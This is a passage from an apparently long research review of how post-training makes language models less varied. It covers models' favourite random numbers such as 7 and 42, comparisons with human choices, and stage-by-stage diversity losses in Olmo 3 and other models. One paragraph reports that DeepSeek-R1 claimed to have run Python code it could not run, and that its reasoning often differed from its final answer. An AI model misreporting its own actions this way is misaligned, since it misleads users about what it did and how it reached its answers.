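| OLMo-2-7B | 0.063 | 0.520 | 29.1 | 13.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.475 | 0.924 | 15.4 | 1.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.276 | 0.645 | 24.1 | 9.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.225 | 0.504 | 25.3 | 12.1 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.360 | 0.626 | 21.4 | 8.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.498 | 0.739 | 15.4 | 6.4 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.145 | 0.260 | 28.3 | 24.4 |

Google's gemma-3-4b changed the most. Its base version was about as unpredictable as a fair choice among 28 or 29 numbers, while its tuned version answered 17 more than 99.9 percent of the time. OLMo-2-7B also changed a lot, but its tuned version was still about as unpredictable as a fair choice among 13 numbers. Hugging Face's SmolLM2-1.7B moved only from 0.145 to 0.260, and a user who asked it for a few numbers would probably not notice anything wrong. The tuned models did not all favour the same number, and a base model's favourite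 was a poor predictor of its tuned version's favourite.

Tuning therefore made each model less uniform, but the tuned SmolLM2-1.7B was still closer to uniform than five of the base models in the table, four of which were from Alibaba's Qwen family. The base versions of Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-1.5B were already about halfway to the maximum distance from uniform. Exposure to assistant-style data during pretraining might explain this, but Ansari did not test that explanation. We can't tell much about the effect of tuning from a tuned model's distance from uniform unless we also know the distance of its own base model.

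If tuning were as likely to flatten a distribution as to sharpen it, all 15 pairs would move in the same direction by chance about six times in 100,000. As Ansari acknowledged, this calculation wrongly treats the models as independent. Eight of the 15 pairs are Qwen models, three are Llama models and two are Gemma models, and models from one developer probably share training data and methods. Counting each of the five developers once gives five results in the same direction, which would happen by chance one time in 16. The size of the changes is stronger evidence of a real effect. In 10 of the 15 pairs, the distance from uniform at least doubled and rose by more than 0.3.

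The result also holds for ranges other than 1 to 30. Because the largest possible distance depends on the range, Ansari also divided each median distance by the maximum for its range. The scaled medians were between 0.20 and 0.24 for the base models at all five ranges, and between 0.74 and 0.85 for the tuned models. Neither set of medians rose steadily as the range grew.

At 1 to 10, the range closest to the one West and Potts used, the median distance was 0.190 for base models and 0.736 for tuned models. The tuned median is nearly four times as large, which would make chi-squared about 15 times as large if the pattern of deviations stayed the same. The two studies thus roughly agree on the size and direction of the effect, despite using different methods and mostly different models.

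The sampler can't explain the difference either. At a temperature of 1, the largest effect of top-p truncation was 0.082, which is less than the smallest effect of tuning in the table, 0.115.

### Did the base and tuned models get a fair comparison?

Both studies prompted the base and tuned models differently. West and Potts used each tuned model's recommended chat format, and also told Llama-Instruct that it was an expert at following instructions. They gave the base models the request as plain text, sometimes worded slightly differently, because a base model often responds better to text that sets up a context than to a direct command.

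Ansari gave the base models two example questions with answers before the real question. The first was a request for a number between 1 and 7, with the answer 4, and the second was a request for a number between 1 and 12, with the answer 9. The tuned models were given no examples.

The two example answers in Ansari's prompt, 4 and 9, could have affected the spread by encouraging base models to vary their answers or by giving them a number to copy. Ansari made copying easier to rule out by using example ranges that did not appear in the test, and neither 4 nor 9 was the base models' most common favourite at any range. West and Potts tested Llama 3.1 models with no examples in the prompt, and the base models were still closer to uniform than their tuned versions, so examples can't fully explain the difference.

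The prefilled "Answer: " is another possible source of bias, because it changes what a tuned model would normally write. Ansari also tested the tuned models in their ordinary chat format, without the prefilled text. The ten most skewed results for the range 1 to 30 came from five tuned models, each appearing once in each format. For four of the five, the distance from uniform differed by no more than 0.02 between the formats. The fifth, Qwen3-1.7B, was 0.921 from uniform without the prefilled text and 0.960 with it, and its favourite number changed from 12 to 15. Prefilling therefore did not create the concentration in these five models, but the format may matter more for models with a weaker preference.

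A more informative test would give the tuned models the base models' prompt as plain text, without any chat format. Neither study reports this. Janus's experiments with OpenAI's models suggest that the format could matter, since text-davinci-002 gave fairly even probabilities when it continued a Python session but not when it answered a question. If the tuned models in these studies became more uniform outside the chat format, then tuning would have changed mainly how they answer as assistants, and much of the base model's spread would remain. If they stayed concentrated, the change would be more general. The distinction matters little to someone using a chat product, which puts every request into a chat format.

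Each study relied mainly on one wording of the request, in English, so the results don't show how much the wording matters. Tuned models favoured certain numbers both when West and Potts asked explicitly for a uniform choice and when Ansari asked only for a random integer, so this preference does not depend on leaving the desired distribution unstated. But text-davinci-002 favoured different numbers under different prompts, so the prompt probably affects the exact distances in the table more than it affects the direction of the change.

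### How far do the results extend?

Ansari tested no model larger than 8 billion parameters. Three runs with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model failed because the computer ran out of storage. Results from the larger Llama models in the other study suggest that the effect persists as models get larger. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) reports a similar narrowing in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's answers to written questions, where the average number of distinct groups among ten answers fell from 9.26 to 3.58.

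The 15 pairs show no simple trend with model size. The smallest tuned Qwen3 model was 0.504 from uniform. The other three were between 0.92 and 0.96, and the largest was the closest to uniform of those three. Among the tuned Llama models, the 3-billion-parameter model was closer to uniform than both the smaller and the larger one. Ansari drew no conclusion about size, because models of different sizes can also differ in their training data and methods. West and Potts compared sizes within one family more cleanly, apart from a difference in numerical precision, but they covered only two sizes.

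Ansari turned off written reasoning in the four Qwen3 models, so their results come from a setting that many users would not encounter. But the overall finding does not depend on Qwen3, because the tuned model was also further from uniform than its base model in all 11 other pairs.

The largest change, from 0.135 to 0.966 for gemma-3-4b, also has less support than some of the others because it comes from only one computer. The gemma-3-4b models returned no valid probabilities on Ansari's second computer, and Ansari did not identify why. The base version of gemma-3-1b, which showed the second-largest change, had the same problem, and only 34 percent of its output on the first computer consisted of valid answers. OLMo-2-7B is a better example of a base model that spreads its answers evenly, because it almost always gave a valid answer, although Ansari ran it only on the second computer.

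Independent replication would be especially useful because Ansari's paper is a single-author preprint. Ansari released the code and the calculated distributions, so other researchers can check the analysis without repeating all the runs. The leading commercial assistants would be much harder to test this way, because their developers generally don't release the base models and outsiders can't read the full set of next-token probabilities. Researchers could sample such an assistant's answers and find that it favours 7, but without the base model they couldn't tell how much of that preference came from tuning.

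### The effect of tuning is not necessarily the effect of RLHF

Ansari compared base models with the chat versions their developers released, which have usually been through several stages of post-training. The comparison can't show whether one stage caused most of the change, or whether a later stage partly reversed the effect of an earlier one.

West and Potts cited RLHF as a leading example of the training they were investigating, but none of their four recipes used RLHF as Ouyang and colleagues described it. Three of the four included DPO, and the reinforcement learning in Tulu-Full used verifiable rewards instead of a reward model. The experiment is therefore evidence that post-training makes models' random numbers less uniform, but it does not directly test RLHF.

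In their experiment, Tulu-SFT was already much more skewed than the Llama 3.1 base model, even though it had no preference fine-tuning or reinforcement learning of its own. A model can therefore strongly favour one number without a preference stage in its own training. Preferences may still have entered indirectly through the example answers, as they may have with OpenAI's text-davinci-002.

The later stages may have added to the skew, since both Tulu-DPO and Tulu-Full were further from uniform than Tulu-SFT. Llama-Instruct was the furthest from uniform, but Meta used different training data and a different combination of methods, so its ranking doesn't show which of these was responsible. The comparison between successive Tulu checkpoints is the clearest, but it covers only one recipe and one family of base models.

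## Which numbers do models favour, and why 7 and 42?

Most chat models favour 7 when asked to pick a random number between 1 and 10. They agree much less on wider ranges. Between 1 and 100, the most common favourite is 42, but many models favour 47, 57 or 73, and successive models from one developer can differ. People also favour 7, so models may have learned their favourites from human writing. The evidence for this is fairly good for 7 but weaker for 42.

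### Surveys of chat models

In October 2023 the company LenioLabs found that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured 42. *LLMs have favorites numbers*, by the data company Gramener, recounts this result and reports Gramener's own April 2024 test of three models. Gramener asked each model for only a random number from 0 to 100, at temperatures from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. In this test GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured 47. Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku favoured 42, with 47 also very common, and Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro favoured 72, with 42 second. Gramener does not report the number of calls. The change in GPT-3.5 Turbo could reflect an update to the model or a difference between the two tests.

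All three models rarely gave single-digit numbers, multiples of 5, or numbers with repeated digits such as 11 and 33, and they often gave numbers ending in 7. Gramener recognised these as human habits but could not explain why every model gave 56 and 73 so often.

Coronado-Blázquez (2025), in *Deterministic or probabilistic?*, ran a much larger survey of six models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0, Llama 3.1, Mistral, Phi-4 and a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The prompt was "Give me a random number between 1 and X", where X was 5, 10 or 100, with an instruction to return only the number. The survey covered seven languages and six temperatures from 0.1 to 2, with 100 separate calls for each combination, or 75,600 in total.

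The most popular answers were 3 and 4 for the range 1 to 5, 5 and 7 for 1 to 10, and 37, 47 and 73 for 1 to 100, where 42 also stood out. Asked for a number from 1 to 10, GPT-4o-mini, Phi-4 and Gemini 2.0 answered 7 about 80 percent of the time. The prompt's language made a large difference in some models. At a temperature of 2, Gemini answered 7 every time in English, but 54 percent of the time in Spanish and 34 percent in Japanese. DeepSeek-R1 favoured 5 in Chinese, and Llama 3.1 favoured 8 in Chinese and Russian.

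Coronado-Blázquez also scored each set of answers with a "randomness index", which is harder to interpret than the tallies because its formula divides by the square root of the temperature. The same set of answers would score about 4.5 times higher at a temperature of 0.1 than at 2.

DeepSeek-R1 wrote out its reasoning before it answered, sometimes for several minutes. In about 60 percent of calls it proposed simulating dice, coins or something similar, and in about 30 percent it proposed using the date or time. It often claimed to have run a Python program, though it had no means of running one. In many calls it abandoned these schemes and named a number, often mentioning 42 or 73 as well-known choices. Its answers were still only about as varied as those of Mistral, which did not reason first. Its final answer often differed from the number it had settled on in its reasoning, so the reasoning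 is poor evidence of why the model gave a particular number.

*One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) covers newer models. Bruckner sent short questions, including a request for a random number between 1 and 100, to 165 models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers. Most models answered this request 30 times in each of four languages, at a temperature of 1 with reasoning switched off. In English, GPT-4o divided its answers mainly among 42, 37 and 57, while the other models Bruckner singled out each had one clear favourite. Four summaries of Bruckner's data give counts for individual OpenAI models: *GPT-4 Behavioral Fingerprint* (2026), *GPT-4o (2024-11-20) Behavioral Fingerprint* (2026), *GPT-4.1 Behavioral Fingerprint* (2026) and *GPT-5.1 Behavioral Fingerprint* (2026). In the table, the rows for July 2026 come from Bruckner's data and the earlier ones from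 Gramener.

| Model | Tested | Most common answer | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | October 2023 | 42 | Not given |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | April 2024 | 47 | Not given |
| Claude 3 Haiku | April 2024 | 42 | Not given |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | April 2024 | 72 | Not given |
| GPT-4 | July 2026 | 42 | 21 of 30 |
| GPT-4o (November 2024 version) | July 2026 | 42 | 27 of 30 |
| GPT-4.1 | July 2026 | 47 | 22 of 30 |
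| GPT-5.1 | July 2026 | 57 | 10 of 30 |
| Llama 3.3 | July 2026 | 53 | Not given |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | July 2026 | 47 | Not given |
| Qwen3-Max | July 2026 | 42 | 30 of 30 |

Thirty answers are enough to identify a strong favourite but not to describe the rest of the distribution. adunk's *Study* describes a 2026 GitHub experiment in which GPT-4.1 picked a number between 1 and 100 in 10,000 trials. A fair generator would return each number about 100 times, and seldom fewer than 80 or more than 120. GPT-4.1's answers instead had predictable biases similar to people's.

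These favourites are specific to one version of a model on one service. Bruckner used the whole set of questions to compare the same model on two providers in 34 cases. In 10 of them, the answers differed enough to resemble those of two different models. The survey also left out models that always reason before they answer, including some flagship chat models that appeared to do so invisibly. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) asked 105 models for one-word answers to 96 prompts such as "Name a tree". Reasoning made the answers more conventional in 22 of the 25 models where it could be switched off. Leaving out reasoning models may therefore matter, but whether reasoning has the same effect on number choices is unknown.

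### The favourite depends on the range

The small open-weight models that Ansari tested agreed closely on short ranges and much less on long ones. The table counts conditions, not models, because Ansari tested most tuned models twice, with and without prefilling. The 13 conditions that favoured 42 could therefore represent as few as seven models.

| Range | Leading favourite, tuned | Conditions | Leading favourite, base | Conditions |
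|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 3 | 30 of 33 | 3 | 13 of 16 |
| 1 to 10 | 7 | 28 of 33 | 7 | 11 of 16 |
| 1 to 20 | 14 | 12 of 33 | 15 | 5 of 16 |
| 1 to 30 | 17 | 14 of 33 | 17 | 6 of 16 |
| 1 to 100 | 42 | 13 of 33 | 50 | 4 of 16 |

When picking from 1 to 100, the tuned models favoured 73 in six conditions, and 47 and 53 in two each. The favourites in Coronado-Blázquez's study (37, 47 and 73) all appeared in Ansari's results, but none was the most common. This disagreement is not surprising, because the two studies used mostly different models and models differ widely.

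A preference for numbers about two-thirds of the way along the range would explain why the models chose 7 out of 10 and 14 out of 20, but not why they chose 17 out of 30 or 42 out of 100.

Tuned models favoured 17 in only 2 of 33 conditions on the range 1 to 20, despite its reputation as the typical random number there. It did lead at 1 to 30, but the paired comparisons don't support the idea that tuning teaches models to answer 17. After tuning, its probability rose in 10 pairs and fell in 5. In gemma-3-4b it rose from slightly below the uniform share to near certainty, while in Qwen3-1.7B it fell from more than five times the uniform share to about a hundredth of it.

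### Which numbers do models avoid?

Tuned models are more alike in the numbers they avoid than in the numbers they favour. Ansari compared how often models chose numbers from several groups with how often a uniform choice would. In the table, a value of 1 means no preference, and lower values mean avoidance. The rows for odd numbers instead compare odd numbers with even ones, and values above 1 mean that odd numbers are more likely. Each value is a median across conditions.

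| Group | Models | 1 to 20 | 1 to 30 | 1 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The number 1, against the average interior number | Base | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| | Tuned | below 0.0001 | below 0.0001 | below 0.0001 |
| The highest number, against the average interior number | Base | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| | Tuned | below 0.0001 | below 0.0001 | below 0.0001 |
| Multiples of 10, endpoints excluded | Base | 0.99 | 1.12 | 0.92 |
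| | Tuned | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Other multiples of 5 | Base | 1.31 | 1.33 | 1.10 |
| | Tuned | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| Odd numbers, against even ones | Base | 1.09 | 1.01 | 1.16 |
| | Tuned | 1.64 | 1.24 | 2.09 |

The base models already returned the endpoints only about a third as often as other numbers, and the tuned models almost never did. The models returned the two endpoints at similar rates, even though 1 is common everywhere and the upper limit changes with the prompt.

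Base and tuned models differ more sharply on round numbers. The base models chose multiples of 10 about as often as chance would predict and slightly favoured other multiples of 5. Tuned models avoided both, especially multiples of 10. The evidence is best for the range 1 to 100, which has nine multiples of 10 below its upper limit. The range 1 to 20 has only one, so that column shows only how models treat the number 10.

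The preference for odd numbers is easy to exaggerate, because a model can appear to favour them just by nearly always answering 17 or by avoiding multiples of 10, which are all even. Ansari therefore removed the multiples of 5, the endpoints and each model's favourite number before comparing the rest. Tuned models still chose odd numbers more often in 27 of 33 conditions at 1 to 100. At 1 to 20 and 1 to 30 they did so in only 21, which could plausibly be chance. All 16 base models also leaned slightly towards odd numbers at 1 to 100.

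Some models may favour primes, or they may avoid multiples of 3. Ansari could not tell these explanations apart, because nearly all odd non-prime numbers below 100 are multiples of 3 once multiples of 5 are excluded. Coronado-Blázquez suggested that primes seem more random and described all the popular answers except 42 as prime, but 4, one of the two favourites for 1 to 5, isn't prime either.

### Do people choose the same numbers?

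Psychologists noticed the human preference for 7 long before chat models existed. Kubovy and Psotka, whose study Ansari summarises, asked 558 passers-by for the first number between 0 and 9 that came to mind. They pooled the answers with those from three earlier studies and found that 28.4 percent of 1,770 people had chosen 7, nearly three times the 10 percent expected if every digit were equally likely.

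Kubovy and Psotka conjectured that people try to give an answer that looks spontaneous, and so reject any digit that seems to have an obvious reason behind it. People would reject 0 and 1 because they are endpoints, and 5 perhaps because it is the midpoint. The even digits 2, 4, 6 and 8 form a familiar group, and so do 3, 6 and 9. That leaves only 7, the "oddest" digit. They also found that 27.7 percent of 166 people chose 27 when asked for a number from 20 to 29, but only 15.5 percent of 139 people chose 77 when asked for one from 70 to 79. They suggested that 77 looked too obvious.

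Coronado-Blázquez reports two larger but less formal polls. About 9,000 American college students, asked for a number between 1 and 10, strongly preferred 7. The YouTube channel Veritasium asked 200,000 people for a number between 1 and 100, and popular answers included 7, 37, 73 and 77. When the channel asked which number people would choose least often, respondents named 37 and 73, but the least popular numbers were multiples of 10. This fits the idea that people look for a number nobody else would choose and end up choosing the same ones.

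The exact question matters in studies of people too. Nelson (2013), in *The Consistency of Random Numbers*, asked one group for a random number between 1 and 100 and another for their favourite, and found that neither set of answers was random. Kubovy and Psotka asked for the first number that came to mind rather than a random one, and their range began at 0, so their figure for 7 is only roughly comparable with results from models choosing from 1 to 10.

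Tuned models resemble people in favouring 7 and avoiding endpoints. The Veritasium poll, which used an informal sample, suggests that they also resemble people in avoiding round numbers. Ansari treats this last habit as having no human counterpart in the studies cited, since Kubovy and Psotka's account doesn't include it.

The match fails in other respects. Models overwhelmingly favour 3 in the range 1 to 5, although the conjecture predicts that they will avoid the midpoint. Ansari found only slight avoidance of central numbers, in tuned models choosing from 1 to 100. The conjecture also rules out the favourites 14 and 42, because both are even and 42 is a multiple of 3.

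Even when models and people share a favourite, models choose it far more often. Among people, 28 percent choose 7, which is a clear preference, but three of the models in Coronado-Blázquez's survey gave 7 about 80 percent of the time. Models also agreed with each other more than people do, with 7 the favourite in 28 of Ansari's 33 tuned conditions. This agreement matters because comparing one model with a crowd may be unfair, since one person asked repeatedly might also keep saying 7.

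Parikh found the same difference with words. For 14 categories with suitable human data, Parikh counted each model's most frequent answer as one vote. The leading answer received 75 percent of the models' votes, compared with 34 percent of people's. Models and people shared a leading answer in only five of the 14 categories, although 92 percent of the models' votes went to answers that at least one person had given. The human data came from American undergraduates around 2004, and a broader group would probably have given even more varied answers.

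### Human habits in the pretraining text

The simplest explanation for 7 is that people favour it and base models learn this preference from human writing. As this explanation predicts, 7 was already the favourite for the range 1 to 10 in 11 of Ansari's 16 base models and in those that West and Potts tested. The differences between languages also fit, since people who write in different languages may favour different numbers. But this is only suggestive, because Coronado-Blázquez did not compare the models' answers with the habits of people who speak those languages.

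Coronado-Blázquez ruled out the simpler explanation that models repeat whatever number is most common in their training text. Under Benford's law, 1 is the most common leading digit in many collections of numbers, but chat models almost never answer 1. Parikh's results with words are also evidence against it. When asked to "pick a word", the 105 models answered "serendipity" 46 percent of the time, though it ranked only 113th in general usage among the 122 words they gave. The models' top answer was the one most common in general usage in only 14 of the 96 categories.

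This is not a serious problem for the explanation, which depends on how often writers give 7 when asked for a random number. Neither Benford's law nor a word count measures that.

Round numbers are harder to explain this way. Ansari's base models gave multiples of 10 about as often as expected by chance, and their most common favourite for 1 to 100 was 50. If people avoid multiples of 10 when they choose at random, and base models imitate those choices, the models should avoid them too. Perhaps much of the relevant text consists of examples and exercises, where writers choose convenient numbers without trying to seem random.

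Tuning may then lead a model to answer with a number that fits the description "random", using associations from pretraining. Parikh saw something similar when 44 models named "an unusual fruit". They gave 12 different fruits, compared with four for a plain request for a fruit, but 44 percent of the answers were durian and 34 percent rambutan. The models had moved from the typical fruit to the typical unusual fruit, and 37 or 73 could likewise be the typical random number, although nobody has tested this directly.

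Parikh's measurements of open base models also support this. For each category, Parikh compared the probabilities these models gave to about six of the answers most popular across the 105 models. The base models already ranked the most popular answer first in 56 to 68 percent of categories, compared with 17 percent by chance. So the base model often has a weaker preference for a tuned model's favourite word. Numbers appear less predictable, since a base model's favourite number was a poor guide to its tuned version's in Ansari's pairs.

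### The fame of 42

Gramener and Coronado-Blázquez attribute the popularity of 42 to Douglas Adams's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, in which a computer gives 42 as the answer to the ultimate question of life, the universe and everything.

The fame of 42 is the obvious candidate for explaining why some models favour it despite a general preference for odd numbers. Once Ansari had removed each model's favourite and the other numbers described above, all but 6 of the 33 tuned conditions preferred odd numbers in the 1 to 100 range. At least 7 of the 13 conditions that favoured 42 must therefore have otherwise preferred odd numbers, so something specific to 42 seems to have outweighed that preference.

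If the joke spread through text on the web, base models should favour 42 as well. Some do, but not strongly. Three of Ansari's 16 base models favoured 42 when the range was 1 to 100, while four favoured 50, and janus found a slight preference for 42 in the original GPT-3.

The fame of 42 does not explain why so many models favour other numbers. OpenAI's models have favoured 42, 47 and 57 at different times, although all of them presumably learned from text that mentions *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, and 47 is not nearly as famous. The novel's joke makes 42 at most one of several strong candidates, and something in each model's later training determines which one it favours.

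Researchers could test this by comparing 42 with other even numbers across ranges where it has no other advantage, such as 30 to 60 and 40 to 90. They could also compare languages in which the novel is well known with those in which it isn't. Coronado-Blázquez's data include seven languages, but the published comparison for Llama 3.1 groups 42 with its neighbours up to 47, so readers can learn little from it about 42 itself.

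### Examples in the post-training data

Post-training data may contain requests for random numbers, and the example answers would reflect the habits of whoever wrote them. Even a few examples could matter if they were consistent, because a model rarely sees this kind of request. These habits could also explain why tuned models avoid round numbers while base models do not.

Ansari raised this hypothesis but considered it untestable, saying that no post-training data is public for any of the models in the study. That is wrong for at least one of them, since the Allen Institute for AI (AI2) released the supervised and preference datasets for OLMo 2 along with the models. OLMo-2-7B would also be a good test case because its base version gave 17 a probability of 3.8 percent in the 1 to 30 range, close to the uniform 3.3 percent, while the tuned version gave it 19 percent, more than any other number.

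Parikh has already done this kind of search for the word "serendipity", which appears in 395 of the 2.15 million examples in the supervised data for AI2's OLMo models. Some of the data shows a model using software tools, and there an imaginary random-word tool returns "serendipity" 21 times, more than any other word. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3.1 base model never gave the word in 199 valid answers to "Pick a word", but after supervised fine-tuning it did so in 27 of 198.

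The match is suggestive, but it does not show that those examples caused the preference. A 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model never gave the word in 50 answers at any stage, so the examples may not be enough on their own. Searching the OLMo 2 data for 17 would be harder because numbers appear in text for many unrelated reasons. Researchers would have to find the requests for arbitrary numbers and count the replies. If 17 was common among them, retraining the model without those examples would show whether they affected the preference.

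### Copying from other models

A favourite number could also pass from one model to another through training text, as it may have done with text-davinci-002. Gramener wondered whether Claude 3 Haiku had learned 42 from GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had favoured 42 six months earlier. Gramener offered no evidence for this, and 42 is so popular that a coincidence would not be surprising.

There is better evidence that related models share their habits. Coronado-Blázquez dropped Perplexity's Sonar models from the survey because their answers were very similar to those of DeepSeek and Llama, the families they derive from. Bruckner compared models on a set of short answers and found that a model's closest match belonged to the same family 59.5 percent of the time, against 18.4 percent by chance. Parikh found that related models also shared particular rare answers more than their general tendency to avoid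 popular answers would predict.

Related models usually share base weights or training data as well as any copied text, so a resemblance between them does not show how a favourite number was passed on. The resemblance does affect how we count favourites. In Bruckner's data, one model that its vendor markets as its own was as close to an open-weight Qwen model as two samples from a single model usually are. If both favoured 42, that might count as one piece of evidence for the number's popularity rather than two.

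Later training can also erase the resemblance. Nvidia built one of its Nemotron models from Llama 3.3, but that model's answers in Bruckner's survey were closer to those of Qwen models than to those of any Llama model. Training on text from Qwen models could explain this, but so could other changes in post-training, and Bruckner did not test which was responsible. A controlled experiment would train copies of one base model on answers from teacher models that favour different numbers, then check whether each copy came to favour the same number as its teacher.

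## Which stage of post-training narrows the output?

Finding a model's favourite number in its training examples might explain why it favours that number, but not how much each stage of training narrowed its output. Among the number experiments, only the Tulu models that West and Potts tested allow a comparison of successive stages. Researchers have compared stages more often on longer texts, such as summaries, stories and solutions to mathematics problems. They disagree about whether SFT, DPO or reinforcement learning removes the most variety. The most detailed comparison suggests that this depends on the training data and on how much variety the earlier stages have left.

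### Summaries before and after RLHF

*RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* had to rely on models whose training OpenAI had only partly described. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, avoided this problem by training their own. They started with LLaMA 7B, an early open-weight model from Meta, and fine-tuned it on about 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries to produce the SFT model. They then trained a reward model on about 64,000 human comparisons between summaries, and used it to train the SFT model further with PPO. This produced the RLHF model, so any difference between the two must come from the PPO training.

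Each model wrote 16 summaries for each of 500 posts, at a temperature of 1. One measure of diversity counted distinct word sequences, with a correction for length. Another used a separate model to judge whether sentences from different summaries contradicted or implied each other. The third compared embeddings. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 if they point in the same direction and about 0 if the texts are unrelated, so the diversity of a set of texts is

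D = 1 − (average cosine similarity over all pairs)

Sixteen identical summaries would score 0. Eight copies of one text and eight of an unrelated text would score 0.53, because 64 of the 120 pairs would differ. Fifteen copies of one text and one unrelated text would score 0.125.

The researchers calculated these scores in two ways. For diversity within prompts, they compared the 16 summaries of a single post. For diversity across prompts, they compared one summary of each post, so a low score would mean that the model writes similar text whatever the prompt, like the model whose stories all ended at a wedding party.

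The RLHF model's answers to the same prompt were much less diverse than the SFT model's in both wording and embeddings, but the two models did not differ meaningfully on the measure of contradictions. Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with OPT, an older family of Meta models. The table gives the embedding scores.

| OPT model size | Within prompts, SFT | Within prompts, RLHF | Across prompts, SFT | Across prompts, RLHF |
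|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| 350 million | 0.46 | 0.12 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.48 | 0.15 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| 2.7 billion | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| 6.7 billion | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

RLHF cut the diversity of outputs for the same prompt by more than two-thirds at every model size. The largest model's 16 summaries were more alike than a set of fifteen identical texts and one unrelated text would be. The evidence that RLHF also reduces diversity across prompts is much weaker. The researchers describe their result as the first rigorous demonstration that RLHF causes mode collapse across prompts, but the differences were small, and the largest OPT model showed none on this measure.

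These results show that RLHF can remove variety that remains after SFT. They can't show which stage removes more, because the researchers did not measure the base models. SFT might already have removed a large share of the original variety.

The result also did not extend to general instructions. In initial experiments with SFT and RLHF models from another project, AlpacaFarm, Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful difference in diversity. They suspected that the problem lay in their diversity measures, which suit short texts better than long answers. Another possible reason is that the SFT model was trained on answers written by text-davinci-003, itself an RLHF model, so RLHF may have indirectly narrowed the SFT model's output too.

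The Conjecture researchers had expected the KL penalty to limit collapse. Kirk and colleagues trained summarisation models with penalties from 0.01 to 1, but higher penalties made the summaries worse and less diverse for the same prompt, although a stronger pull towards the SFT model should have made them more diverse. This suggests that the training did not find the best balance between reward and penalty, but Kirk and colleagues did not explain the result.

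### Varied predictions and varied texts

In *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024), O'Mahony and colleagues also trained a series of models under controlled conditions. They distinguished the diversity of a model's next-token predictions from the diversity of the texts it generates, and found that SFT and reward-based training affected the two differently.

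A model can easily have low entropy per token and still write different stories. Suppose it starts a 300-token story with one of two words, each with a probability of one half, and is certain of every token after that. Its entropy averages only 0.002 nats per token, yet it writes two different stories. A stage of training could therefore make a model more certain of each token without making its stories much more alike. It could also make the stories more alike without making the model much more certain of each token, as the commenter who compared the OpenAI models' poems pointed out.

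### Thirteen versions of Olmo 3

Neither of these studies followed a current model through every stage of its training. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras did so in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, using 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. One was the base model, and the other 12 came from three lines of post-training:

- Think writes out its reasoning before it answers. Its SFT used about 2.3 million examples written by two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO and reinforcement learning followed.
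- Instruct answers directly. Its developers started from the Think model after SFT, then fine-tuned it on about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, including several GPT models. DPO and reinforcement learning followed here too.
- RL-Zero skips SFT and DPO. Its six versions are the result of applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model, with rewards for mathematics, code, following instructions or a mixture.

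The researchers gave each version 15 tasks, including summarisation, programming, mathematics, story writing and questions on which people's values differ. Each version answered every prompt 16 times, and the researchers removed any written reasoning before comparing the answers. Their main measure was the type of embedding score Kirk and colleagues used. They also calculated a Vendi score, which converts the similarities into an effective number of different answers, much as the exponential of entropy gives an equivalent number of equally likely options. For example, a set of 16 answers containing eight copies each of two unrelated texts has a Vendi score of 2.

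On average, the base model's 16 answers amounted to about 3.4 different ones, and those of the final Think and Instruct models to about 1.8. For stories, the number fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. The final Think model's stories used more varied wording than the base model's but were much more alike in content. Their score for distinct word sequences was 0.80, up from 0.23, while their embedding diversity was 0.20, down from 0.54.

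The models ran at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95, which makes their output less varied than full sampling would. To see how much this mattered, the researchers also ran the base model at its recommended temperature of 1, with a top-p of 0.7. Its embedding diversity was 0.37, compared with 0.32 in the main experiment, a difference too small to account for the fall to about 0.12 after post-training. They reported this check only for the base model, so the exact losses in diversity might differ at a temperature of 1.

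### How much did each stage remove?

The next table gives the average change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's embedding diversity.

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | None | None | −7 | 93 |

SFT caused nearly all of the loss of variety in the Think line, and DPO caused a large part of it in the Instruct line. Reinforcement learning made little difference on average in either line. It preserved most of the variety when applied directly to the base model.

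Results differ greatly between tasks, which the averages don't show. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems, TruthfulQA of questions about common misconceptions, and HumanEval of programming problems.

| Task | Think: SFT | Think: DPO | Think: RL | Instruct: SFT | Instruct: DPO | Instruct: RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries (XSum) | −80 | −6 | +6 | −37 | −44 | 0 |
| GSM8K | −64 | −6 | 0 | −39 | +21 | −37 |
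| TruthfulQA | −66 | −13 | 0 | −8 | −48 | −12 |
| HumanEval | −73 | −7 | +9 | −73 | −4 | 0 |
| Stories | −56 | −6 | −1 | −49 | −9 | −4 |

For Instruct, DPO removed almost half of the base model's variety on TruthfulQA. On GSM8K, DPO increased variety, but reinforcement learning then removed more than DPO had added. On programming problems, SFT accounted for nearly all of the loss in both lines. No single stage was the main cause in every case, even among models built from the same base.

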